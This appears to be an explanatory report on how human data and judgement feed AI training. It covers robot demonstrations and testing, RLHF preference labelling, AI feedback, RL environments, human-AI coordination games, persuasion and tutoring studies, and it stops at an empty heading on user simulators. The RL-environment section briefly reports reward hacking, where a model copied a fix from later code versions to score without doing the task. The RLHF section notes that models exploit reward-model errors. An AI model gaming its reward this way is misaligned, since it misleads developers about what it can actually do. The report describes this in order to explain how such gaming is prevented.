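Human video was not enough without robot data. Zheng and colleagues tried to teach their robot to fold a shirt from one robot demonstration and 100 human ones. The robot succeeded 88% of the time when its model had already trained on both the 20,854 hours of human video and a small set of matched recordings, in which people and robots did similar tasks in front of the same camera setup. If either was left out, it failed. The researchers conclude that human video amplifies robot data but does not replace it.

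Levine's prediction that more powerful models would gain less from surrogate data has held up less well. Xiaomi trained models of three sizes on the same 20,000 hours of gripper recordings and then on the same robot data. Success rose with size, from 61% for the smallest model to 75% and then 79%. The larger models might have done better for other reasons, but the surrogate data did not cancel out the advantage of size. DYNA-2 also became better at predicting robot actions with every increase in human video, up to a million hours.

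DYNA-2 used at most 140 hours of robot data, about one hour for every 7,000 hours of human video. If "replace" means doing without robots entirely, Levine is right so far. If it means avoiding the years of teleoperation implied by Goldberg's 100,000-year estimate, human video has removed much of the need, at least for robots that practise each task first. The case is weaker for robots that have to handle new tasks without practice. In the broadest test of that ability, GE-Act 2.0 failed more than half the time despite using tens of thousands of hours of robot data.

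None of these studies measured how many hours of human video would match one hour of robot data. To find out, a developer would have to spend the same budget on each and compare the results. Surrogate data clearly helps, but without that comparison, Levine could still be right that real data is the better purchase.

### When more demonstrations stop helping

Some tasks resist more data of any kind. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, studied how many demonstrations a simulated robot arm needs as a task becomes more exacting. In their main task, the arm had to push a square peg into a square hole, and they varied the clearance, P, from 10 millimetres down to 4. For a fixed success rate, the number of demonstrations, N, followed

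log N = m ÷ (P − c) + n,

where m and n are constants fitted to the results and c is the finest clearance the system can ever reach. For the standard setup, c was 2.35 millimetres. As P approaches c, the fraction grows without limit, and so does the amount of data. Tightening the clearance from 7 to 4 millimetres raises log N more than four times as much as tightening it from 10 to 7.

Better equipment and better demonstrations lowered the limit, c. Removing the camera on the robot's wrist raised c to 3.85 millimetres, while changing how the demonstrator worked reduced it to 1.27. The original demonstrator was a program that made small corrections at the mouth of the hole and succeeded about 98% of the time at a clearance of 5 millimetres. Its replacement pushed the peg straight in and succeeded only about half the time, but the team kept only the successful attempts. These were easier to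 imitate because the camera images made the correct next movement clearer.

For precise work, then, a few hundred clean demonstrations may be more useful than thousands of hesitant ones. The experiments ran entirely in simulation, with models trained from scratch on a single task, so large-scale pretraining might also lower the limit, as DYNA-2's success with the lockbox key hints.

### Testing still takes robots

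Developers have to test whether a new policy is better than the old one, however they obtain the training data. Telling a 50% success rate from a 60% one takes about 385 trials of each policy, by the formula for comparing two proportions. At two minutes per trial, including resetting the scene, one comparison takes about 26 robot-hours. Ten robots could finish in under three hours, but a laboratory may want to compare dozens of versions, and a person usually has to reset the scene and judge the result.

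Published tests are often much smaller. GE-Act 2.0 reports 10 trials per task for each combination of robot and amount of data. If a robot succeeds in 5 of 10 trials, its true success rate could easily be between 24% and 76%, so the results for single tasks are rough. The average over 100 tasks is accurate to within about 3 percentage points. Even at 10 trials per task, the whole study took 8,000 trials, or about 270 robot-hours at two minutes each.

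The location of the test also matters. DYNA-2 and its predecessor, DYNA-1, both passed nearly all of Dyna's quality checks on the company's own premises, so more trials there would not have shown how much their performance differed elsewhere. At customers' sites that were new to both models, DYNA-2 passed 87% of the time and DYNA-1 only 46%.

AutoEval and RoboArena, two projects from 2025, make robot testing faster but still need physical robots. In *AutoEval*, Zhou, Atreya and colleagues used a learned model to judge whether each attempt succeeded and a separate policy to put the objects back. The robots could then run day and night with almost no human help, and the results closely matched tests people ran by hand. At that pace, one robot would finish the 26-hour comparison in just over a day, instead of more than three working days. For the method to work, the robot must be able to reset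 the scene itself, which is harder after breaking an egg than after opening a drawer.

*RoboArena*, by Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, spreads the testing of robot policies across seven universities. Evaluators ran pairs of policies on the same type of robot, without knowing which was which, and recorded the one they preferred. Each evaluator chose the tasks and surroundings. A ranking of seven policies based on more than 600 of these comparisons was more accurate than one from conventional testing in one place. The method covers a variety of settings, but it doesn't show how often a policy will succeed at a particular task.

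Learned simulators could replace most tests on real robots. Gao and colleagues ran several versions of a fruit-packing policy in 20 real scenes and then in DreamDojo, a learned simulator, starting from the same images. The simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.995, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. But DreamDojo often gave higher success rates than the real robot achieved, because it was poor at generating subtle failures. A simulator with this flaw can help a developer pick the best version, but the developer can't use it to tell a customer how often the robot will fail. The test also covered only one task, and versions of a policy from different stages of training can differ so much that they are easy to rank.

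Simulation saves time because many chips can run trials in parallel and nobody has to put objects back. A single simulated trial is not necessarily quicker than a real one. DreamDojo's fast version generates about 11 frames a second on one chip, which is roughly real time for this kind of robot video. People still watched and scored the generated videos, although software could probably take over that job.

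Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team ran a broader check in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025). They adapted the company's video generator, Veo, to predict what a two-armed robot would see, and used it to test eight versions of a policy on five tasks. The simulator correctly predicted which versions would do better, including in scenes with unfamiliar objects and backgrounds. The team checked these predictions with more than 1,600 real trials, which would take over 50 robot-hours at two minutes each. A developer can then use the simulator for many later tests without repeating those trials, but has to check it again when the robot or the type of task changes.

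The robot maker 1X already uses a learned simulator to choose between versions of its policies, and reports that the simulator's results correlate highly with real tests. It found that the simulator improved with more recordings of robots acting on their own. These recordings include the fumbles and dropped objects that expert demonstrations leave out, and Gao and colleagues suggest using them to make DreamDojo cover a broader range of actions. Developers therefore need recordings of real robots failing before they can build a simulator that predicts failure accurately.

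## What do human judgements still supply to the training of language models?

People used to supply most of the feedback in post-training by choosing the better of two answers. Software and AI models now do much of the scoring, but people still write the principles, problems, tests and scoring guides that scoring relies on. People also label preferences, and their labels are most useful where AI models judge badly.

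### From human choices to a reward

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors first wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the team fine-tuned an existing language model, GPT-3, to imitate those answers. The fine-tuned model then generated four to nine answers to each prompt in a second set, and contractors ranked them from best to worst. Ranking saves time because one ranking of nine answers provides 36 pairwise comparisons.

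The team used these pairs to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, r. The Bradley-Terry formula turns two such numbers into a prediction about which answer a person will prefer:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction. During training, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of the person's actual choice, which is 0.31 if they chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. The program adjusts the reward model to minimize the average penalty.

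In the last stage, the language model answers further prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody has to read them. But the reward model only approximates human preferences, and the language model can learn to exploit its mistakes. Ouyang and colleagues therefore trained the language model to maximise

r(answer) − β × ln(p_new(answer) ÷ p_start(answer)),

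where p_new and p_start are the probabilities that the current model and the starting model give to the answer, and β sets the size of the penalty. An answer that has become much more likely than it was at the start loses some of its reward, which keeps the model close to behaviour that people have judged. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a later method, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons themselves.

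Raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the original GPT-3 85% of the time. They even preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with less than a hundredth as many parameters as GPT-3.

### How much labelling it took

OpenAI used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors to label data for InstructGPT. They wrote example answers for about 13,000 prompts and ranked four to nine answers for each of about 33,000 prompts, which gives between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairwise comparisons. The reinforcement learning stage used another 31,000 prompts with no human labels.

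In 2023, Meta collected 1,418,091 human comparisons of model answers for its open model Llama 2. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the company stopped collecting human-written answers after 27,540 and put the effort into comparisons instead, because a check of 180 examples showed that the model's own answers were often as good.

Meta collected comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive versions of the chat model as the batches came in. Each version produced different answers from the last, and a reward model can quickly become inaccurate on answers unlike those it was trained on. Meta therefore collected new comparisons of the latest model's answers before each round of training. Hiring more raters could not have merged these rounds into one, because each round needed answers from the model trained in the previous round.

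### Disagreement and reading time

InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. The reward model predicted their choices 72% of the time, about as well as another contractor would have.

Extra raters can average out careless mistakes. Suppose that every comparison has a right answer and that each rater independently finds it with probability q. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if they agree 73% of the time, q² + (1 − q)² = 0.73 and q is about 0.84. A majority vote of three raters would then be right about 93% of the time, at three times the cost. But *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI study, found significant disagreement even between labellers who understood the task in the same way and were trying to be consistent. If people want different things from an answer, a majority vote hides the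 minority's view instead of correcting a mistake.

Comparisons between similar answers are the least informative. Meta asked its raters how strongly they preferred the answer they chose. Its helpfulness reward model predicted 81% of their choices when they had called one answer significantly better, but only 55% when they had called the difference negligible or were unsure. Raters also agreed with each other less often when the answers were similar. If a model's answers become more alike as it improves, each new comparison will be less useful for training it.

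The time per judgement varies with the material. For *Flaw or Artifact* (2025), three students each spent about six hours judging whether a model's answers were correct, making 10,800 simple judgements in total. That is six seconds per judgement, and at $75 per student, each judgement cost about two cents. Two typical Llama 2 answers run to about 350 words, which takes a minute and a half to read at 240 words a minute. Reading the answers in all 1.4 million comparisons would take about 35,000 hours, so 1,000 raters could do it in a working week. Meta's raters also wrote the prompts, which took additional time. A large company can manage this volume, but the successive rounds were harder to speed up.

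Adding raters or giving them more time helps little when a task is too hard for them to judge. Alignment researchers study this as a separate problem.

### What developers use now

Large developers still collect human preferences. Google (2026) lists them in a July summary of Gemini's training data. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, paid workers help improve its models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people used Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026 and generated about 133 million exchanges with its models. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations instead of only rating fixed answers, so the number of exchanges is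 not a count of preference labels.

But human preferences are now only one source of feedback among several, and each of the others still requires some human work.

| Source of feedback | What people still provide |
|---|---|
| AI feedback | Written principles, sample judgements and labels for difficult cases |
| Automatic checks in mathematics and code | Problems, correct answers and tests |
| Rubrics | The criteria and how much each one counts |
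| RL environments | Simulated software, tasks and graders, and checks that the tasks are sound |

### AI feedback, and where human labels still help

With AI feedback, a model reads two answers and a set of written principles, such as "prefer the answer that admits uncertainty", and picks the answer that follows them better. Developers then train on its choices as they would on a person's. Anthropic introduced the approach in 2022 under the name Constitutional AI. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts the cost of an AI preference at less than a hundredth of a human one, and describes AI preferences as low in noise but high in bias. A model tends to repeat its mistakes, so asking it again does not average them out, whereas asking a second human rater might.

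*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) compared human and AI labels by using each to filter a pool of existing preference data. The starting reward model averaged about 71 points on a set of benchmarks. Training on the AI-filtered data raised that average by 0.1 points, compared with 2.3 points for the human-filtered data.

Raters did much better when they had help. In a second test, raters who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the reward model by 0.4 points. This could be chance, since the datasets they worked on differed by up to 0.6 points before anyone labelled them. The gain was 1.1 points for raters who also had AI-written notes on what a good answer needed, and 3.2 points for those who followed a strict protocol and could use search engines and AI assistants. People and AI therefore produced the best "human" labels together, with a person making the final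 decision.

Liu and colleagues did not compare human and AI labels at equal budget. A fair comparison of that kind would include far more AI labels, because human labels cost at least a hundred times as much. The team's results suggest that AI labels would not have matched human ones through quantity alone. When they added 12 million pairs of uncurated public data, many probably labelled by AI models, the reward model got no better than the one they started with. They also note that their AI judges may have been too weak, and newer models may do better.

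Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, tested whether a few human labels are enough if they go to the right cases. GPT-4o first labelled every comparison in two public datasets, using written principles and some examples. The team trained a reward model on these labels, then looked for comparisons where its prediction was uncertain or conflicted with GPT-4o's label, since those labels were the most likely to be wrong. They replaced a batch of them with human labels, retrained the reward model and repeated the process. Finally, they trained language models on the finished labels with DPO and used another AI model to judge how often the trained models beat the starting model.

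| Source of labels | Wins on assistant answers | Wins on summaries |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| AI, with 6–7% human labels chosen at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| AI, with 6–7% human labels on likely mistakes | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

For assistant answers, AI labels alone produced no improvement, and the same small number of human labels helped far more when the team targeted them at likely mistakes. For summaries, AI labels alone were nearly as good as human ones. Combining AI labels with targeted human labels beat using only human labels, which the team attributes to leaving out noisy data.

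The savings may be smaller in ordinary use, because the labels in this experiment appear to have been cleaner than those raters usually produce. The team's targeted reward model agreed with the human choice in about 90% of test comparisons of assistant answers, while Meta's best reward models agreed in only 72% to 75% of comparisons from the same Anthropic collection.

Developers can also use disagreement between AI judges to decide which cases need a person. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) compared AI judgements of grammar corrections with those of four people. The AI choice matched the human consensus 77% of the time when three AI judgements were unanimous and 58% when they were split two to one, though the test had only 50 pairs of each kind. *Who Should We Listen to More* (2026) describes a similar approach that spends a limited human budget on selected comparisons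 and uses AI labels for the rest.

Software can also make a small set of human labels more useful by extending it to similar cases. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) did this with a hundredth of a dataset's 50,000 labels. In a small human evaluation, the resulting model beat one trained on all the original labels when both used one training method, but lost when both used DPO, which is more sensitive to wrong labels. The benefit of extending labels this way therefore depends on how well the training method tolerates errors in them.

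Some questions have no answer apart from what people think, such as whether an assistant has shared too much of someone's private information. For *PrivacyAlign* (2026), several people compared two answers to each prompt, marked what each had leaked or left out, and explained their preference in writing. An AI judge then used these notes to score new answers to the same prompt, so the developers could reuse one round of human work for many answers.

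Even with this kind of reuse, human labelling can slow research. Liu and colleagues went through eight rounds of labelling and retraining but tested the parts of their method only on the first, partly because of the "long annotation intervals" in the full process. After the eight rounds, however, they expanded to 26 million comparisons with no further human labels.

### Tests and rubrics

In mathematics and programming, software can often score an answer without a model of human taste. It compares the final number with the correct one, or runs the program against a set of tests. People write the problems and tests, but they are now needed for less of this work. Transformer describes how an AI model can generate many mathematics problems and keep the ones whose answers pass a check.

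Tests cover only what their writers thought to test. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and their suppliers for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI in early 2026. One researcher told them that many programs can pass the same tests, but some are better designed than others. Judging the design requires either a person or a rubric.

An expert writes a rubric once, and an AI judge applies it to every attempt. Suppose a lawyer's rubric for summarising a contract gives three points for stating how either side can end it, two for the notice period and one for plain language. A summary that misses only the notice period scores four out of six. The judge doesn't have to decide what matters in a contract, only whether the summary meets each criterion. But if the lawyer forgets a criterion, the model gets no reward for meeting it.

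### How people build an RL environment

An RL environment contains the software that a model can act on, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program. Each task adds an instruction and a grader. In one of Barber and Denain's examples, the model has to build a pivot table of revenue by region, and the grader compares the result with a reference solution. One such environment can support hundreds of tasks.

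Building the environment is mostly engineering, and AI can speed it up, although one researcher complained of suppliers who use AI to produce buggy copies of websites. Designing good tasks depends more on knowledge of the field, because the designer has to know what an analyst would really be asked to do and what counts as doing it properly. It also helps to have used the latest models enough to know where they fail.

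The designers then have to check that each task is neither too easy nor impossible. Reinforcement learning compares several attempts at the same task, so a model learns nothing if all of them succeed or all of them fail. Several interviewees wanted at least 2% to 3% of attempts to succeed, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. If every attempt fails, another person may have to solve the task without seeing the answer, to show it is possible. Once the model succeeds about 70% of the time, a developer might replace the task with a harder one. A good task can therefore remain useful for several versions of a model, whereas Meta needed new preference labels for each version.

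The hardest part is often preventing reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. In one programming exercise, a model could look up later versions of the code and copy the fix. Designers find such loopholes by running models on the task and reading what they did, then repair the grader. One founder said this takes "many many iterations". Each iteration needs a person who can recognise a false success.

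### From crowd workers to specialists

Data companies that mainly sold human labels, including Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing, now sell RL environments as well. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) predicted that developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task and switch from low-paid contractors to full-time experts who spend months on the work. They expected a model's attempt at one task to reach about 500,000 tokens within a year. At $15 per million tokens and 64 attempts per task, the computing would cost $480 per training run, or $2,400 if the developer used the task in five runs. Saving a few hundred dollars on the task itself makes little sense if a bad task wastes that much computing.

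Their company, Mechanize, sells such tasks, and prices had not risen that far by early 2026. Most prices Barber and Denain heard were between $200 and $2,000 per task, with $20,000 as a rare extreme. Developers have also added specialists without giving up large numbers of less specialised people, as Anthropic's 50,000 feedback workers show.

People in the industry disagree about whether experts are scarce. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding them "isn't that hard" and that the real bottleneck is managing them and checking their work. A researcher had trouble making sure that contractors were not having an AI model do the job. However, Peter McIntyre of Trajectory Labs finds top red-teamers scarce. Both accounts may be right, since far more people can prepare a financial spreadsheet than can break into a well-defended AI system.

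Recording experts at their normal jobs would spare them from designing tasks, but Transformer reports that the recordings are probably too unstructured for current training methods to use directly. For now, someone has to turn the expert's work into a task with a grader.

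## Which capabilities can be learned only by interacting with real people?

An automated grader can check a pivot table, but it can't tell whether a particular student will remember a lesson next month. Developers may therefore need people to test whether a model has a skill such as teaching, even if the model can learn that skill without them.

### Three ways a skill can depend on people

Success at some skills is defined by how a person responds. A persuader succeeds if the listener's opinion changes, and a tutor succeeds if the student can later solve the problem alone. Somebody has to measure that response, however the AI learned the skill.

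For other skills, success doesn't depend on anyone's reaction, and people are just the cheapest source of the training signal. A developer might pay students two cents for each answer they mark right or wrong because that costs less than writing a reliable checker that could replace them.

A model also learns some skills in pretraining, from text that people wrote for other purposes, without interacting with anyone. The table sorts seven abilities into these groups, and two of them belong in more than one.

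| Ability | Role of people | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching something a student still knows next term | They define success, though text carries part of the skill | Only the student's later work shows it |
| Changing someone's mind about a policy | They define success, though text carries most of the skill | Models beat expert persuaders with only a prompt |
| Comforting someone in distress | They define success | The same words can soothe one person and annoy another |
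| Negotiating a price | They define success | Software can score the price, but the other side decides whether to accept it |
| Cooperating with a stranger in a simple game | They are a convenient signal | Varied artificial partners can replace them in training |
| Solving a maths problem | They are a convenient signal | A program can check the answer |
| Writing a formal letter | Text already carries the skill | Pretraining text is full of examples |

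### Learning to play with others, without others

Games provide the clearest evidence because researchers can leave out human data completely and see what goes wrong. In self-play, a program learns by playing copies of itself. Self-play can be enough when two players have exactly opposed interests, since a strategy that holds up against a perfect opponent does at least as well against one who makes mistakes.

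In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues tried self-play on Diplomacy, a board game in which all players move at once. Their program, DORA, learned a two-player version without human data. It then played 26 games against top human players, who could practise against it beforehand, and averaged 78% of the available score after a correction for luck.

The full game has seven players, who in this version can't talk and have to form alliances through their moves. One player's army can support another's attack only if the two orders match exactly, so when there are several good plans, it matters which one the other players expect. Bakhtin and colleagues put one DORA among six copies of SearchBot, a program built on records of human games. DORA scored 11%, below the one-seventh (14.3%) that an equally good player would score. A single SearchBot among six DORAs scored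 1.1%.

DORA therefore played well among its own copies, but it relied on conventions that no other player shared. Even a DORA from one training run scored only 3% to 8% among six copies of a DORA from another. A program that started from human games before improving through self-play did far better, scoring 36% against the six SearchBots. All the opponents in the seven-player tests were programs, so these results are indirect evidence about people. A follow-up project, *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), kept its training close to human play, much as the penalty in RLHF keeps a language model close to its starting point.

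*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) reports tests with real people in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and a score. The paper uses a small example to explain why a partner's mistakes matter more than an opponent's. In a competitive game, the program chooses a move that guarantees it at least 3 points, and it gets 7 because the opponent blunders. In a cooperative game, it chooses a move worth 8 points if its partner plays perfectly, but the partner makes a mistake and they get 1.

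The team recorded 12 to 17 games between people in each of five kitchens. They trained a model to imitate the players, then trained a cook by reinforcement learning with that model as its partner. In games with 60 people, this cook outscored the cooks trained by self-play in three kitchens and roughly matched the best of them in the other two. The self-play cooks had rigid habits. In one kitchen, they used only one of the two pots and waited for its soup while the person filled the other.

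Carroll and colleagues thought it possible, but unlikely, that the imitation model had helped only because it behaved erratically, and that any sufficiently varied partner would have worked as well. Two years later, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, showed that varied partners could provide most of the benefit. They trained 32 AI cooks by self-play from different random starting points and saved each one as a beginner, an intermediate and an expert. They then trained one more cook with all 96 as partners.

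In games with 114 people, teams with this cook delivered more soups than teams with a cook trained on human data, and the participants preferred it. When Strouse and colleagues left the less skilled partners out of training, deliveries with a simulated human player fell from 10.6 to 4.7 per game. However, they recorded only five games between people in each kitchen and used half of that data to train the other cook, so they showed that training with 96 artificial partners works better than training on a very small amount of human data.

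Artificial partners can replace people only if the designer knows what the partner wants. Strouse and colleagues say that their method needs a known, fixed reward and may produce poor partners if that reward doesn't match how people approach the task. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person making tomato soup because they dislike onions. A cook trained by Strouse's method ignores this preference and adds onions, which makes the soup worthless.

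The artificial partners also have to cover the conventions that people use. Overcooked has few conventions, such as whether to walk round the kitchen clockwise or anticlockwise. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes an AI cook trained on deliberately different conventions. It scored higher than an expert human partner in a test with 25 people in one kitchen, by a margin that chance would produce about one time in twenty. Diplomacy has more than 10²⁰ possible actions per turn, and even two runs of the same program settled on incompatible conventions, so a pool of 96 partners would probably miss most of the conventions that matter there.

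So the two results are compatible. In a simple game with a complete reward, people are a convenient source of varied partners. When the reward leaves out some of what the partner wants, or there are too many conventions to generate, the missing information has to come from people.

### Persuasion is mostly in the text already

Unlike DORA, which started from nothing, language models begin with many human conventions, because their pretraining text is full of people arguing, teaching and bargaining. The best measurements of how much this helps them come from studies of political persuasion.

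*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 models for about nine minutes, and rated it again. A model's effect is the average final rating in its group minus the average in a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A small open model moved opinions by about 6 points, though its only further training was on general conversations.

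The researchers then used people's responses to make models more persuasive. Training open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most successful conversations had no significant effect. They also trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's mind, and used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. Selecting replies this way added 2.3 points for open models but only about 0.6 for commercial ones, perhaps because the commercial models' candidate replies were too similar to each other. By comparison, telling a model to focus on facts and evidence added about 2.3 points over a plain instruction to be persuasive.

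Human responses therefore taught the models something new, but the strongest models gained little. The method only chose among replies a model could already write, so reinforcement learning on the same responses might add more. Such training might also have side effects, since the reward model made the open models' claims slightly less accurate.

Small gains also take many people to detect. Suppose final ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points after adjusting for participants' initial opinions. By the usual conventions, detecting a gain of 2.3 points then takes about 670 people per group, and a gain of 0.6 points takes about 9,800. If better models have less to learn from people, detecting each further improvement will take a larger study.

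General models can now persuade people better than experts can, with only a prompt. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared them with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours preparing and competed for cash prizes. The models still moved opinions 4.6 points further, and in another experiment they beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. Their advantage seems to come from how much information they can deliver. When limited to human message lengths and typing speeds, a model only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

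This result suggests that a model can overtake a champion debater without first practising on thousands of listeners. It doesn't prove that text alone is enough, because developers have already post-trained commercial models, partly on human preferences. The researchers also needed 6,923 listeners to get this result.

It is less clear how far this extends to comforting and negotiating. In a fundraising experiment in the same study, participants rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers, so models may also be able to learn from text how to sound comforting. But only the person in distress can say whether they feel better a week later. The study didn't test experienced negotiators, and the models' main advantage may help less in a negotiation, where saying more can reveal how much one is willing to pay.

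### An hour of tutoring and a term of it

General models also teach well over a single hour. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) gave students a practice test for the GRE, an exam for graduate school applicants, then an hour with a human tutor, an AI tutor or unrelated videos, and then a second test. The AI tutors were 13 general models with two simple prompts. Across 2,383 participants, the AI tutors raised scores by about 6 percentage points more than the videos did. On average, they did 0.6 points worse than the human tutors, which counted as equivalent under the study's rules. No group practised alone, so some of the gain may have come from doing the problems rather than from the tutor.

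The study also shows why measuring teaching requires students. Expert tutors compared the models' lesson plans and practice problems, but some models they rated poorly still produced learning gains similar to those of human tutors. In the maths sessions, faster replies were associated with more messages from students, more correct practice answers and larger learning gains. A developer who trained a tutor only on experts' opinions of its lesson plans could easily miss this link.

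*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in five British schools that recorded what human tutors add to an AI tutor's messages. Google and the education company Eedi had human tutors check every message from LearnLM, a model fine-tuned for teaching, before any of the 165 students saw it. The tutors approved 76% of messages with at most a tiny change. Of their edits, 44% adjusted the pace, often because a student who already had the answer was tired of further questions, and about 20% changed the tone. Students who had worked with the supervised AI got the first question on the next topic right 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for those with a human tutor alone. The supervised AI's effect could plausibly range from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better.

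More questioning can still help students learn, even if it tests their patience. In *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), students whose AI tutor guided them to correct their own mistakes scored 0.24 standard deviations higher on related questions than students who received explanations, roughly the difference between the 50th and 59th percentiles. The guided sessions took nearly twice as long. Developers have to learn from students how long a tutor should keep asking questions.

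Longer trials have had less encouraging results. Liu, Sweet and colleagues, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, studied 2,379 undergraduates at a large American university. In comparisons between sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. Across all courses, the estimated drop was 0.29 standard deviations, with weaker evidence. Students with the tutor also participated much less in the course's online activities, which a one-hour experiment could not have shown.

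*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) discusses the GRE result alongside a study in which a little maths practice with AI may have helped struggling middle-school pupils. That study used a different tool with different students, so it doesn't contradict the GRE result. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) found that students generally did better while they had an AI tool, but that results were mixed once they had to work without it. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence as especially thin on whether students remember what they learned or can apply it elsewhere. Training on text has taught models much of what a tutor does in an hour, but it is much less clear that they have learned how to support a student through months of study.

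### Silver and Sutton's case for experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue that models should learn mainly by acting and observing the results. The essay covers far more than interaction with people, but it makes the strongest general case for learning from their responses.

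Silver and Sutton argue that developers have used most of the best human data, or soon will, and that a model that copies what people know won't discover what nobody knows. The persuasion results show that imitation can go further than this suggests, since a model can combine the knowledge of many writers and deliver it faster than any one of them. But the models beat the debaters by presenting more information, not by finding new insights, so Silver and Sutton could still be right that imitation won't lead to discoveries.

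Their next premise is that experience is a better source because it doesn't run out. An agent produces more of it whenever it acts, and the data improves as the agent does. This works well when the environment is software, as it was for DORA. When the environment is a person, each extra hour of experience takes an hour of someone's time. The 2025 persuasion experiments involved more than 91,000 conversations, or about 13,700 hours at nine minutes each. Developers also need the right people to agree to take part, and people who agree to take surveys may respond differently from those who don't.

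Silver and Sutton then argue that rewards should come from an action's consequences, not from a person's judgement of it beforehand. A rater who reads a cake recipe can reward only what already looks good, while someone who eats the cake can report that an odd recipe worked. In StudentBench, experts' ratings were an unreliable guide to how much students learned, which supports this argument. The danger is that training a model on a measured consequence will improve that measure at the expense of everything else. A tutor rewarded for exam results might teach only what is on the exam. Silver and Sutton propose letting users adjust the reward when they are unhappy with the results, which brings back human judgement as a check on the goal.

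Training on users' reactions is already possible on a small scale. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) describes a method that learns from past conversations, including the feedback users gave in their own words, and reports clear improvements. The researchers expect major gains from a deployed model that keeps learning from its own conversations, but their experiments used only a fixed set.

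The last premise is that agents should learn from months or years of continuous experience instead of short, separate conversations. A health assistant could then aim to improve a patient's fitness a year from now, and a tutor could aim to improve what a student knows at the end of the course. But if a developer has to wait ten months to see the effects of each round of improvement before starting the next, five rounds take more than four years. Silver and Sutton accept that learning from the physical world takes time, and suggest that this could slow AI's self-improvement.

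Education research already faces this delay. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a trial in Taipei that compared two ways to order the problems in a Python course, mainly by students' scores on an exam after about five months. *One Click Away* reports on a two-year trial of Khan Academy's AI tutor in 18 Tennessee schools. Northcutt and colleagues measured only immediate gains, partly because new models can make a long study outdated before it is published.

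A developer with a steady supply of new students could start some every day, without waiting for earlier students to finish. After the first ten months, ten-month results would arrive daily, but they would always be for a ten-month-old version of the tutor. Those results would still be useful if old and new versions affect students in similar ways, which is harder to assume when the models change quickly.

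The other way to save time is to train on an early sign of the later effect, such as a test the next day. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants in their 2026 persuasion study again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The immediate ratings correctly predicted which would have the larger effect later, but greatly overstated how much of the change would last. A developer can't know how well an early sign predicts the later effect until someone has waited to measure that effect at least once, and may have to check again when a new model teaches or persuades differently.

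## Can simulated people stand in for real ones?

Developers could avoid much of the wait for people if language models could stand in for them. A language model that acts as a human user or study participant is called a user simulator. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) found a model that could play the customer in tests of customer-service agents for less than two cents a conversation. At that price, simulating the customers needed to train an agent on 64 attempts at each of 1,000 tasks would cost about $1,100. Real people would need about 10,000 hours for the same conversations, at the nine or ten minutes each that Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) allowed their human participants in *Lost in Simulation*.

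Artificial partners were enough to train an AI to play a cook in a simple video game, but conversation is harder to imitate. Simulated people are useful for rehearsing a study or catching obvious faults. They are much worse at predicting what a particular person will do or how people will respond to something new.

### How to make a simulated person

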